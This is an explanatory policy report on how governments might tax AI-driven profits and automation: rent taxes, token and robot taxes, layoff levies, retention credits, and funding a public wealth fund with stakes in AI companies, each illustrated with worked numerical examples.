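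Both the normal return and the amount of capital can be disputed. With a normal return of 15%, the AI company's tax falls to $3.75 billion. Capital is harder to determine, because AI companies spend heavily on researchers and on training models, which leaves no building or machine to value. If the company had spent $40 billion on research and training and the law counted it as capital, the tax at a 10% normal return would be $3.3 billion. The law would then need a rule for how quickly a model loses value, because a rival may overtake it within months.

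The government could tax only sustained returns by letting companies subtract earlier shortfalls, plus interest, from later rent, so that they would owe nothing until their investors had made up those shortfalls. If the AI company had earned $10 billion less than its normal return the year before, it could add 10% interest and subtract $11 billion from this year's $15 billion of rent. It would pay 30% of the remaining $4 billion, or $1.2 billion. Korinek and Lockwood suggest a simpler version for a much more automated economy, a windfall tax that starts when returns pass a set threshold.

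The government would also have to decide which returns are "AI-driven". Taxing only the companies that develop AI models would be easiest, but it would miss the larger gain in the earlier example, where software replaced a $100,000 worker and the supplier gained $40,000 while the employer gained $67,650. Comparing the employer's profit with its average before it bought the software would catch that gain, but it would also catch gains unrelated to AI, such as those from lower interest rates or a rival's bankruptcy. If companies had to report AI profits separately, they could shift costs into the AI business to make those profits look smaller. Google uses AI in search, advertising and cloud computing, so any split of its profits between AI and everything else would be partly a guess.

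The simplest solution is to tax unusually high returns, or rent, at every large company, whether or not it is labeled an AI company. The economic case for taxing rent doesn't depend on which technology produced it. Faivre and Cen argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that governments should match each tax to a specific harm or objective. If the objective is to replace lost wage taxes, taxing a dollar of rent from a patented drug is as useful as taxing a dollar of rent from AI. The political drawback is that drug companies and card networks would also fight the tax.

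### The effect on innovation

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that successful innovators usually earn more than their innovation cost them, because rivals can't compete freely with them. They call this excess "innovator rents". In a footnote, they see little reason to think innovation or investment would have changed much if the government had told Bill Gates in advance that it would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

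Korinek and Stiglitz also dispute that redistribution interferes with free markets. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, workers would insure themselves against a technology that cut their wages, and innovators would pay out. Nobody sells that insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something no one has invented yet. On this view, a tax that compensates workers partly replaces the missing insurance. They accept that there is a limit, since innovators who gave up all their returns would have little reason to make an effort.

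The main objection is that a huge profit may be the reward for a bet that usually fails. Suppose ten startups each spend $1 billion, nine fail, and one returns $15 billion. The investors put in $10 billion and get back $15 billion, which is $4 billion more than a normal return of 10% would have given them. But the formula applied to the winner alone gives $13.9 billion of rent, and a 50% tax on that takes almost $7 billion. The investors are left with about $8 billion, less than the $10 billion they put in. If they had expected that, they would not have funded any of the ten.

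A government can avoid this by sharing the losses too. If it pays each failed startup half of its $1.1 billion shortfall (the $1 billion it lost and the $100 million normal return it didn't earn), it pays out almost $5 billion and keeps $2 billion, which is half of the true rent. The investors are left with $13 billion, so they would still have invested. Norway does something similar. It taxes oil profits at 78% but refunds most of the tax value of companies' losses, and oil companies still drill there.

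Korinek and Lockwood warn that treating gains and losses equally is difficult in practice. At a 50% rate, the US government would have owed OpenAI more than $6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 alone, and few members of Congress would want to defend that payment. Under current law, by contrast, a startup that fails may never get a tax benefit from its losses.

The Gates example also fits AI less well than the software industry of the 1970s. Microsoft needed little outside money to start, so the main question was whether its founders would still have done the work at a higher tax rate. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, from investors who could have put the money elsewhere. A tax on very large payoffs makes such an investment less attractive, even if founders work just as much.

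Some historical evidence supports the objection. Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues compared US patents with tax rates across the 20th century and found that higher taxes on personal and corporate income reduced patenting and led inventors to move to other states. But moves between states don't reduce the national total, and the taxes they studied fell on income in general, so their result is better evidence against a higher corporate rate than against a loss-sharing tax on rent.

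A new tax can't deter investments that companies have already made, but it risks leading investors to expect similar taxes in the future. Korinek and Lockwood add that a profit that looks like rent today may be a fair return on a risk someone took years ago.

AI companies may also earn less rent than their share prices imply. Price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, which Nolan sees as a hint of competitive pressure. If that pressure lasts, a tax on rent will raise little money but also deter little investment.

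### Moving profits abroad

A company can keep its researchers in the US and still move its profits abroad. Suppose an American AI company arranges for its Irish subsidiary to own the rights to a new model, and pays the subsidiary $10 billion a year to use them. The company deducts the fee, which cuts its US taxable profit by $10 billion. Ireland taxes large companies at 15%. The US has a minimum tax on foreign profits, but it adds nothing once the foreign rate reaches about 14%. The Treasury loses $2.1 billion, and the company saves $600 million after paying $1.5 billion in Irish tax.

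A higher US rate would increase the saving from shifting profits abroad. The minimum tax on foreign profits would rise along with the ordinary rate, so at 28% the company would owe the US about $330 million, but its saving would still grow to $970 million. Other US rules limit such payments and tax the transfer of existing technology abroad, so the actual saving would be smaller. Congress could remove the extra incentive by raising the foreign minimum further when it raises the domestic rate.

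International cooperation would help, but it has weakened. Most countries have agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American groups from its main provisions. Without cooperation, multinational technology companies would probably use tax havens and transfers between subsidiaries to avoid tax, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026).

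Countries that buy their AI from abroad have more difficulty taxing the profits from it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates the United Kingdom and finds that ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing from AI rent, because the rent leaves the country as a deductible license fee. The paper recommends taxing either AI revenue or the rent paid to foreign owners. Revenue is harder to shift than profit, but a tax on it also falls on companies that are losing money. A 3% tax on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have come to about $510 million if all of it had been taxable, nearly doubling the company's operating loss.

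An advantage of taxing capital gains, provided Congress also deals with stepped-up basis, is that individuals have less room than companies to avoid US tax by moving abroad. The US taxes its citizens wherever they live, and it treats wealthy people who give up their citizenship as if they had sold everything they own the day before.

### Vinod Khosla's plan

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, made a more specific proposal in March 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Khosla would tax investment income at the same rates as wages and use the money to end federal income tax for everyone earning less than $100,000, a group he estimates at more than 100 million people. The headline of Lichtenberg's article attributes the same idea to Altman, but OpenAI does not propose this exemption.

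Khosla says the plan would not increase the overall tax burden. He supports this with an estimate that people earning more than $10 million a year pay 40% of all capital gains tax. The estimate shows who would pay more but doesn't establish that they would pay enough.

In 2022, people with incomes below about $100,000 paid around 13% of individual income tax, or some $270 billion, according to tax data. Americans reported about $1.2 trillion in capital gains that year, and an extra 17 percentage points of tax on all of it would have raised about $200 billion. Dividends, most of which get the same low rates, might have added $50 billion. Together these sums would nearly pay for the plan, but the actual revenue would be lower because some people would put off selling and some gains belong to people below the top bracket.

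An exemption that ended abruptly at $100,000 would also create a cliff. A single worker with a $100,000 salary owes $13,170 in income tax in 2026, so a one-dollar raise could add that whole amount to the worker's tax bill. Giving everyone their first $100,000 tax-free would avoid the cliff, but it would extend the tax cut to high earners and cost far more.

Khosla's plan would make income tax less dependent on ordinary jobs. If the government collects no income tax on a $60,000 salary, it loses no income tax when software takes over that job. It would still lose the payroll tax, and Khosla would use the new revenue for tax cuts, leaving nothing for Social Security or the larger safety net OpenAI wants. The budget would also depend more on the stock market. Reported capital gains fell by about 40% between 2021 and 2022.

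Khosla opposed a 2026 California proposal for a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion, which would have applied to unsold shares. His own plan, as he described it, changes the tax rate on gains but not when they are taxed. A founder who borrowed against their shares and left them to their children would still pay no income tax on the gain.

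## Taxes on automated labor and credits for keeping workers

Higher taxes on profits and capital gains would apply whether or not a company had replaced workers. OpenAI's remaining tax idea targets that replacement, but OpenAI says only that policymakers could explore "taxes related to automated labor". It doesn't define automated labor or specify what the government would measure or what rate it would charge. Depending on those details, the same company could owe nothing or more than $1 million a year.

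Suppose a company has 200 customer support agents who each earn $50,000, and it replaces 100 of them with an AI service that costs $1.5 million a year. Cuts on this scale are realistic. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) notes that Salesforce replaced 4,000 support agents with AI. Each agent cost the company $53,825 a year, including its half of the payroll tax, so it saves about $3.9 million a year before tax. A new competitor that has never employed a support agent buys the same service at the same price.

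### What the government could tax

The best-known design comes from Bill Gates. In an interview covered by Morris (2017) in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, Gates said that a person who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory pays tax on that income, so a robot that does the same work should be taxed "at a similar level". Income tax and both halves of the payroll tax for a single worker earning $50,000 come to $11,470 a year. At that rate, the support company would owe $1.15 million a year for its 100 lost jobs. The competitor would owe nothing, because it has no former employee whose salary could set the tax.

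The calculation also gets harder over time. If the support company's customers double and the AI handles the extra calls, the government has to decide whether the software now replaces 100 agents or more than 100. It could estimate how many people the work would need, but software earns no salary, and Faivre and Cen warn that an AI worker's "pay" may be difficult to measure. Machines are no easier to count. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). EU lawmakers considered making robot owners pay for retraining but rejected the idea in February 2017, according to the World Economic Forum (2017).

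A levy on layoffs would avoid the need to count robots. The company might pay 15.3% of a year's salary for each person it dismissed because of automation, or $765,000 for 100 agents. States already charge higher unemployment insurance taxes to companies whose former workers claim more benefits, but those taxes don't depend on why the worker lost the job, as this levy would. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Executives would have a good reason to give some other explanation if they were taxed for giving that one. New York began asking employers in March 2025 to say on mass-layoff notices whether automation played a part, and none of the hundreds that filed notices over the following months said it had.

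A company can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If 30% of the support agents quit each year and the company hires no replacements, 98 of the original 200 remain after two years and the company owes no levy. The competitor owes nothing either. The levy might also discourage hiring, because the company might later have to pay to dismiss anyone it hires.

Governments could instead reduce the tax deductions that companies get for automation equipment. South Korea's so-called robot tax, for example, is a cut to an existing tax credit for investment in automation. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that the policy may be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

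The American support company would escape such a tax, because it rents its AI and can deduct the yearly fee as an ordinary business expense. If it bought a $3 million system instead, spreading the deduction evenly over five years rather than taking it all at once would cost it about $77,000, assuming it could earn 7% a year on the money. A harsher rule that allowed no deduction would cost it $630,000. The competitor would get the same treatment. But officials would need to decide which purchases count as automation, when the same software can help an agent answer more calls or let the company manage with fewer agents.

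Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden avoid that problem by focusing on data centers. Both would end the immediate deduction for data centers, as Leddy explains in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, objects that this would discourage some construction, might drive it overseas, and would raise little money in the long run. It is right about the revenue, because a slower deduction mostly changes when companies pay tax.

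A tax on computing would bring in new money, though perhaps not much. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed charging data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity and expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. That tax would also fall on data centers that stream films or store company records. Taxing only the computing power used to train AI models would be more precise, but it would discourage the work that improves them. The tax base would also shrink as training became more efficient, as Gordon and Patel note in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*.

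### Taxing tokens

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. AI companies already count tokens to bill their business customers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax that works as a surcharge on the bill, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens would be 10 cents. A fixed charge per token would be arbitrary, because the number of tokens in the same sentence varies by model and language.

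Representative Greg Casar put a version of this into a bill in August 2026. AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Casar told DealBook that the two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token (interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog). A company's tokens are normally worth about what it charges for them, so the 3% calculation would usually determine the tax. The token calculation would matter more when a company gave AI away or bundled it with something else.

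Those rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less, and both increase as unemployment rises. The bill uses a measure of unemployment called U-4, according to PRIA's summary *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. U-4 includes the people in the usual unemployment count plus those who have given up looking because they believe no work is available.

If the AI supplier passed a 3% tax on to its customers, the support company and its new competitor would each pay an extra $45,000 a year. The biggest advantage of taxing AI use is that it treats both companies equally, because the tax office doesn't need to know who used to do the work.

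| Design | What the government measures | Company that replaces 100 agents | New competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the robot like the worker | The former worker's pay | $1.15 million a year | $0 |
| Layoff levy of 15.3% of a year's pay | Dismissals due to automation | $765,000 once, or $0 if agents leave on their own | $0 |
| No immediate deduction | Spending on equipment | $0 if it rents; $77,000 once if it buys a $3 million system | The same |
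| 3% tax on AI revenue | The supplier's sales | $45,000 a year, if the supplier passes it on | $45,000 a year, if the supplier passes it on |

A company could avoid a tax on purchased AI by downloading and running an open-weight model, which its developer has released for others to run. Faivre and Cen think few businesses would build AI from scratch to escape a low tax, but a company that downloads a model doesn't have to build one. Casar's bill would tax the company running the model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Applying that condition again requires proving why a company employs fewer people, which is difficult. A new company could also argue that it never had workforce costs to reduce.

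Enforcement is also difficult because customers see a model's answer but not everything the model did to produce it, so the supplier can misreport how many tokens the model used. Irwin and colleagues want cloud computing providers to check the counts from outside. If that failed, the provider would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, the provider would inspect the system from inside. Google develops AI models and owns the cloud they run on, so it would be checking its own counts.

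### What a payroll-style levy would raise

If companies paid a levy of 15.3%, the combined payroll tax rate, on the $1.2 trillion of wages lost in the test case, it would raise about $184 billion a year. That is more than the $167 billion that Social Security and Medicare would lose, because the levy has no cap on high salaries.

Companies would deduct the levy from their taxable profits, which would lower corporate tax revenue by $39 billion if all the new profit were subject to corporate tax. The federal budget would then gain $68 billion instead of losing $77 billion. If only half of the new profit were taxed, the levy would reduce the loss from $212 billion to about $48 billion.

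No tax office could collect this levy as described, because it would need to know which wages companies would have paid without AI. A tax on AI sales is more practical, but it would need a very high rate to raise as much. The support company pays 30 cents for AI to replace each dollar of wages. At that price, AI suppliers would collect $360 billion in the test case. Casar's starting rate of 3% would raise $11 billion, and raising $184 billion would require a rate of 51%. If competition then halved the price of AI and companies used no more of it, the rate would have to double to raise the same amount.

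Even the 15.3% levy would not save the support agents' jobs. It would add $7,650 to AI's $15,000 cost per job, and the total of $22,650 is still less than half the cost of an agent. The levy would change the decision only where AI costs between $46,175 and $53,825 per job, just below the cost of the worker.

Gordon and Patel see a conflict between the two purposes of an AI tax, raising revenue and slowing the use of AI, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base. A moderate tax mainly raises revenue when AI is much cheaper than a person, as it is for the support company, and mainly prevents companies from replacing workers when AI is barely cheaper.

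### Whether current taxes favor machines

Gates returned to the subject in August 2026 with an essay calling for taxes on tokens and robots. He wrote that employers pay payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot right away, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He told Axios that fixing this would take a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime (*Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, 2026).

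He is right about payroll tax, but the write-off is less of an advantage than it sounds, because employers also deduct wages right away. A company that spends $50,000 on either salaries or equipment lowers its taxable profit that year by $50,000. Without the immediate deduction, the tax code would treat equipment worse than salaries.

The 2025 tax act made the immediate deduction permanent. Under the old law, companies could deduct only 40% of the cost of new equipment at once in 2025 and 20% in 2026, and the rest over several years. The act also restored the immediate deduction for research and software development done in the United States.

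On a $1 million machine that lasts five years, the change is worth about $21,000 to a buyer in 2026, using the same 7% return as before. The employer's half of the payroll tax on $1 million of wages is $76,500. Going back to slower deductions would therefore offset only a small part of the payroll tax. (The interest deduction adds to the advantage of machines when a company borrows.)

This is why opposing groups can both claim to want a neutral tax system. Leddy reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy would change the deduction rules to make them roughly neutral between automation and labor. The Tax Foundation wants neutrality between different investments, which its analysts take to mean that data centers should keep the same deduction as other investments.

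There is also evidence that immediate deductions don't always reduce employment. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis et al., 2021) found that American factories that benefited from earlier versions of the policy invested more and employed more people, though pay did not rise. Cheaper equipment lowered the factories' costs, so they expanded. The finding may not apply to AI, because software that answers customers' questions may affect jobs differently from a machine that needs an operator.

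The strongest research supporting Gates's position is *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020). According to Brown, a research brief by the same economists puts the average tax rate on labor at 25%, and the rate on equipment, software and buildings at 5% in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings's summary of the full paper gives a higher figure for labor, above 28.5%.

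The gap can lead companies to automate when it makes little economic sense. Suppose a worker would do a task for $80 after tax, and a 25% tax raises the employer's cost to about $107. If a machine can do it for $100, the employer saves $7 by switching, but the switch uses $100 of resources to replace work that someone would have done for $80.

In the economists' model, setting taxes on labor and capital at their most efficient levels would raise employment by 4.02%, or more than 6 million jobs today. Companies would then automate the right amount, so a separate automation tax would be unnecessary. If Congress could pass only smaller reforms, employment would rise by 1.14% to 1.96%, and an automation tax would help by stopping employers from replacing workers when doing so saves very little money. The economists suggest combining that tax with lower taxes on other capital, whereas OpenAI suggests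 raising taxes on capital generally.

Their result depends on recent automation having mostly replaced workers without making production much more efficient. The Tax Foundation disputes this, arguing that the model leaves out the useful work that cashiers replaced by self-checkout machines can do instead. How quickly displaced workers find such work matters a great deal, and the study's estimates come from a period before generative AI.

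### When economists favor a robot tax

The standard objection to taxing automated labor is that governments should tax what people buy rather than what businesses use to make it. Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 and software can do it for $80. A $30 tax on the software would lead the company to choose the worker. Production would then cost $20 more than necessary, and the government would collect nothing from the tax. A tax on the finished product would raise money without changing how the company makes it. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, if a government can set its other taxes freely, it should leave business inputs untaxed even when it wants to redistribute income.

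Korinek and Lockwood apply this result to AI. They support token taxes on consumers but would exempt businesses as long as people remain the main consumers in the economy. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt businesses, and they rate the token tax as a low risk to innovation. With that exemption, neither the support company nor its competitor would pay the tax. A consumer token tax may be a sensible way to raise money, but it would fall on people using chatbots at home and miss most of the work that AI takes over.

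Diamond and Mirrlees's conclusion fails when the government can't set its other taxes freely. Income tax, for example, depends on what people earn, not on whether a robot threatens their occupation. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2020), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study an economy in which the cost of automation keeps falling and people choose their skills when they are young. Older workers in routine jobs therefore can't switch occupations. Taxing robots supports those workers' wages, so the best policy is to tax robots until those workers retire, then stop. Keeping the tax longer would encourage young people to train for jobs that machines can do more cheaply.

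AI threatens a different group of workers, those in cognitive jobs. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once these workers start to consider manual work instead, and concludes that this could happen soon.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, used evidence on how industrial robots had affected wages at different income levels to estimate that the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. The rate is low because income tax already does much of the redistribution, and a robot tax is justified only by what it adds. They also show that the best rate may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, contrary to what most supporters of a robot tax would expect.

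If the same range applied to AI services, the support company would pay between $15,000 and $55,500 a year. Casar's 3% rate falls within that range, but the 51% needed to match payroll tax is far above it. AI could well affect wages more than industrial robots did, and that would justify a higher rate.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue for a much higher tax. They start from the fact that workers are also customers. When a company replaces a worker, it keeps all the savings but bears only part of the loss when that worker spends less, and its competitors bear the rest.

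In their illustration, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on products from the affected companies. Replacing a $50,000 worker saves $35,000 but reduces those companies' combined sales by $17,500. If ten companies share the market equally, the one that automates loses only $1,750 in sales. It will replace the worker as long as installing the AI costs less than $33,250, even though the ten companies together lose money once installation costs more than $17,500. A tax equal to the sales that the other nine companies lose would make the company automate only when the ten gain overall, but it would come to $15,750 per job, more than the $15,000 that the AI costs before installation.

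Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task can do this. A tax on profits takes the same share whichever choice the company makes, so it doesn't change which one pays best.

The size of their tax depends on how much spending disappears. In the basic model, company owners spend none of their extra profit on these products and wages don't adjust. Relaxing those assumptions shrinks the problem but doesn't remove it. The model also has no central bank, which would normally cut interest rates if layoffs reduced spending across the economy. The theory therefore supports a tax during a sudden wave of layoffs better than it supports a permanent one. Either tax would still require the government to count automated tasks.

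Korinek and Lockwood add that a tax on technology that replaces workers could lead companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. They expect the tax to stop having this effect if AI eventually leaves human labor with very little value, since there would then be few jobs left to protect.

### Paying companies to keep workers

OpenAI would pair higher taxes on capital with a retention credit for companies that "retain, retrain, and invest in workers" (quoted in CFO Dive). The blueprint gives no further details, but it compares the credit to the research and development (R&D) tax credit, which suggests how it might work.

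Under the most common version of the federal R&D credit, a company gets back 14% of whatever it spends on research above half its average for the previous three years. A company that usually spends $10 million and spends $12 million this year gets 14% of $7 million, or $980,000. It would have received $700,000 without increasing its research, so the extra $2 million added only $280,000 to its credit.

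The support company's agents have been earning a total of $10 million a year. If Congress applied the same formula to wages, the company would get $700,000 for keeping all 200 agents and nothing if it replaced half of them, which works out at $7,000 for each of the 100 jobs at risk. Replacing those 100 agents saves the company about $3.1 million after tax, so the credit wouldn't change its decision. A similar company that would have kept all its agents anyway would also get $700,000. The new competitor would get nothing, because it pays no agents.

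If every employer could claim it, this credit would cost about $840 billion a year, more than four times what the payroll-style levy would raise. Congress could cut the cost by raising the threshold to nearly a company's previous wage bill, but a company that had shrunk for other reasons would then have little to gain from keeping its remaining staff.

Most of the credit's cost would go to jobs that were never at risk. If a company claims $7,000 for each of 100 jobs and would have kept 90 of them without the credit, the government pays $70,000 for each of the 10 jobs it saves, which is more than a support agent earns.

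The United States ran a much larger experiment of this kind during the pandemic. The Paycheck Protection Program lent about $800 billion to small businesses and forgave most of the loans if they kept up their payrolls. David Autor and colleagues (2022) estimated that only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and that keeping one job for a year cost $170,000 to $257,000. Congress could design a credit for AI more carefully than this program, which had to pay out within weeks of its launch, but officials would still have to guess which jobs employers were about to cut.

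The Employee Retention Credit, a separate pandemic tax break, showed how hard such a policy can be to control. It paid up to $7,000 per worker per quarter in 2021. Advisers encouraged ineligible businesses to apply, and in September 2023 the Internal Revenue Service stopped processing new claims because so many looked improper.

Credits for hiring have a somewhat better record. In 1977 and 1978 the New Jobs Tax Credit rewarded companies whose employment grew by more than 2% in a year. Jeffrey Perloff and Michael Wachter found that companies that knew about the credit grew about 3% faster than those that didn't. But growing companies had more reason to find out about it, so the credit probably caused only part of the difference. Pierre Cahuc and colleagues found clearer benefits from a temporary French credit in 2009 for small companies that hired low-paid workers during the recession. Employers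 didn't know the credit was coming, so they couldn't delay hiring until it began.

A credit against AI layoffs would have neither advantage. Employers would know about it in advance, and it would have to last as long as AI remained cheaper than the workers. It would also need to grow as AI prices fell.

A training credit has a more modest aim. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed refunding 30% of what a company spends on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year, Osmonbekov reports. If the support company spent $5,000 on each of the 100 agents it planned to replace, it would get back $150,000. The training might help some of them move to other jobs, inside the company or elsewhere. It could also teach the agents who stay to handle more calls, so the company would need fewer agents.

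Cutting payroll tax would be simpler than a retention credit or an automated-labor tax because the government wouldn't need to define a robot or guess which jobs were at risk. The new competitor would also have the same reason to hire people as the support company. Acemoglu and colleagues find that lower taxes on labor would raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts Congress made between 2000 and 2018. Taking one percentage point off employers' Social Security tax would cost about $106 billion a year, which Congress would have to replace from other revenue to keep the program's reserves from running out sooner. The cut would lower the cost of each support agent by $500, while the AI costs almost $39,000 less than an agent.

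## Where the Public Wealth Fund's money would come from

A retention credit or a payroll tax cut helps people only while they have an employer. The Public Wealth Fund would cover everyone, but it would need to acquire assets before it could make payments.

OpenAI doesn't say where the fund's money would come from, only that policymakers and AI companies should "work together" on the question. It wants the fund to give every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", a stake in the growth that AI brings. Gardels notes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares.

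Some press accounts went further than the blueprint, which commits companies to a discussion and doesn't set aside any tax for the fund. *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week* says AI companies would supply part of the money, and *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence* says a robot tax would pay for the fund.

Since April, politicians and OpenAI have made more specific proposals. AI companies could give the government shares, the government could buy them, or Congress could require companies to hand them over, either once or every year.

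### What happens to the existing owners

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and has 1 billion shares, each worth $100. If it creates new shares and gives them to the government, the same business is divided among more shares, so each share is a claim on a smaller part of it. Investors call this dilution. To own 5% of the company, the government would need about 52.6 million new shares rather than 50 million, because the new shares also increase the total.

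| How the government gets new shares | Shares issued | Price per share afterwards | Existing owners' holding | Government's holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift of 5% | 52.6 million | $95 | $95 billion | $5 billion |
| Tax of 2.5%, first year | 25.6 million | $97.50 | $97.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Tax of 50% | 1 billion | $50 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Purchase of 5% at the market price | 52.6 million | $100 | $100 billion | $5.3 billion, bought for $5.3 billion |

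In the first three rows, the existing owners bear the cost and the company loses no cash. A company can therefore hand over shares even while it is losing money and owes no corporate tax, which may be the position of OpenAI and Anthropic for some time. In the last row, the government pays $5.3 billion into the company, so the existing owners have a smaller share of a more valuable business and lose nothing.

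### A gift from the AI companies

In 2025, Altman reportedly suggested a government stake. By June 2026, OpenAI and the Trump administration had been negotiating for more than a year without setting terms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI might donate a 1% to 5% stake in the company, with no taxpayer money involved.

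Donald Trump endorsed the general idea on June 5, when he was talking about stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He also said that day that executives from leading AI companies would come to the White House to discuss it, "probably next week".

In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had proposed a more definite version, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Every leading American AI developer would give 5% of its shares to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion.

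The same share of Anthropic, at its May valuation of $965 billion, would add $48 billion, bringing the two gifts to about $91 billion. That is the size of Alaska's fund, according to Schena (2026) in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, but Alaska has about 740,000 residents and the United States about 340 million.

It is unclear whether other developers would join, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake*. Anthropic has supported similar ideas, including investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens, but it has not publicly agreed to give up 5%. Google's AI laboratory has no shares of its own to give. It belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, so 5% of Alphabet would be a far larger gift than 5% of the laboratory.

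The talks were still at a "conceptual" stage in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. Neither side has announced terms since.

Even a willing donor would need Congress to act. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) says a deal with the AI companies would probably take new legislation, and Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for one. The closest existing law lets the Treasury accept donated shares only if it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the national debt. A fund that kept the shares would need its own law. So would any payment to citizens, because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only when Congress has approved the spending. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national investment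 fund. But no such fund exists, and an executive order can't create one, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

If OpenAI issued new shares for the gift, all of its owners would bear the cost in proportion to their holdings. Its nonprofit foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so the foundation would supply more than $10 billion of the $42.6 billion. Because the foundation already has a legal duty to benefit humanity, that part of the gift would move wealth from one public purpose to another, although citizens have no claim to dividends from the foundation.

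The main objection is that a gift to the government can win OpenAI favor with it. OpenAI's offer became public days after the White House had asked it to restrict the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to please the administration. The White House's request gave OpenAI another reason to want a friendly government, though it can't have given Altman the idea, since the talks had begun a year earlier.

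OpenAI might gain financially as well. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* suggests that a public stake could help validate the company's valuation as it prepares to sell shares on the stock market. If the government's involvement led investors to value OpenAI just 5.3% higher, the gift would cost the existing owners nothing.

Altman's version, in which every developer gives the same share, would make it harder for OpenAI to gain an advantage over its rivals. The rivals would still be under pressure to give, because a company that declined would be refusing the government that decides when it can release its models. Congress could protect such a company by setting the same terms for everyone in law, but that would turn the gift into a tax.

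### Buying the shares

The government can also buy its stake, as it did in August 2025, when it paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Congress had already set aside most of that money as grants to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip manufacturing, and the administration used it to buy shares instead. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, making the stake worth more than $40 billion, about as much as a 5% stake in OpenAI.

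Intel is an encouraging example but a poor guide to the typical result. Axios notes that chip shares in general rose strongly over those months. The Treasury lost about $11 billion of the roughly $50 billion it invested in General Motors during the financial crisis.

According to Schena, who studies government investment funds at Tufts University, the administration has made 30 deals of this kind since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total. Separate agencies arranged them, and any income goes back to the government without being set aside for a specific purpose. These holdings could become the Public Wealth Fund's initial assets, but Congress would first have to transfer them to the fund.

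AI companies have no equivalent of the CHIPS Act grants, so Congress would have to find the money. Borrowing $42.6 billion at 4.5% interest would cost $1.9 billion a year. If the shares rose by 8% a year, the government would gain $3.4 billion in the first year, or $1.5 billion after interest. If they fell by half, it would have $21.3 billion in shares and still owe the full $42.6 billion. Shares tend to return more than government bonds because their owners take on the risk of such losses, which in this case would fall on taxpayers.

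Paying for the fund with taxes avoids the debt but uses money that OpenAI wants for other purposes. Raising the corporate tax rate to 28% would bring in roughly $115 billion a year from existing profits, enough to buy the OpenAI stake in about five months. The government could not also spend that money on Social Security, which loses $132 billion a year in the test case.

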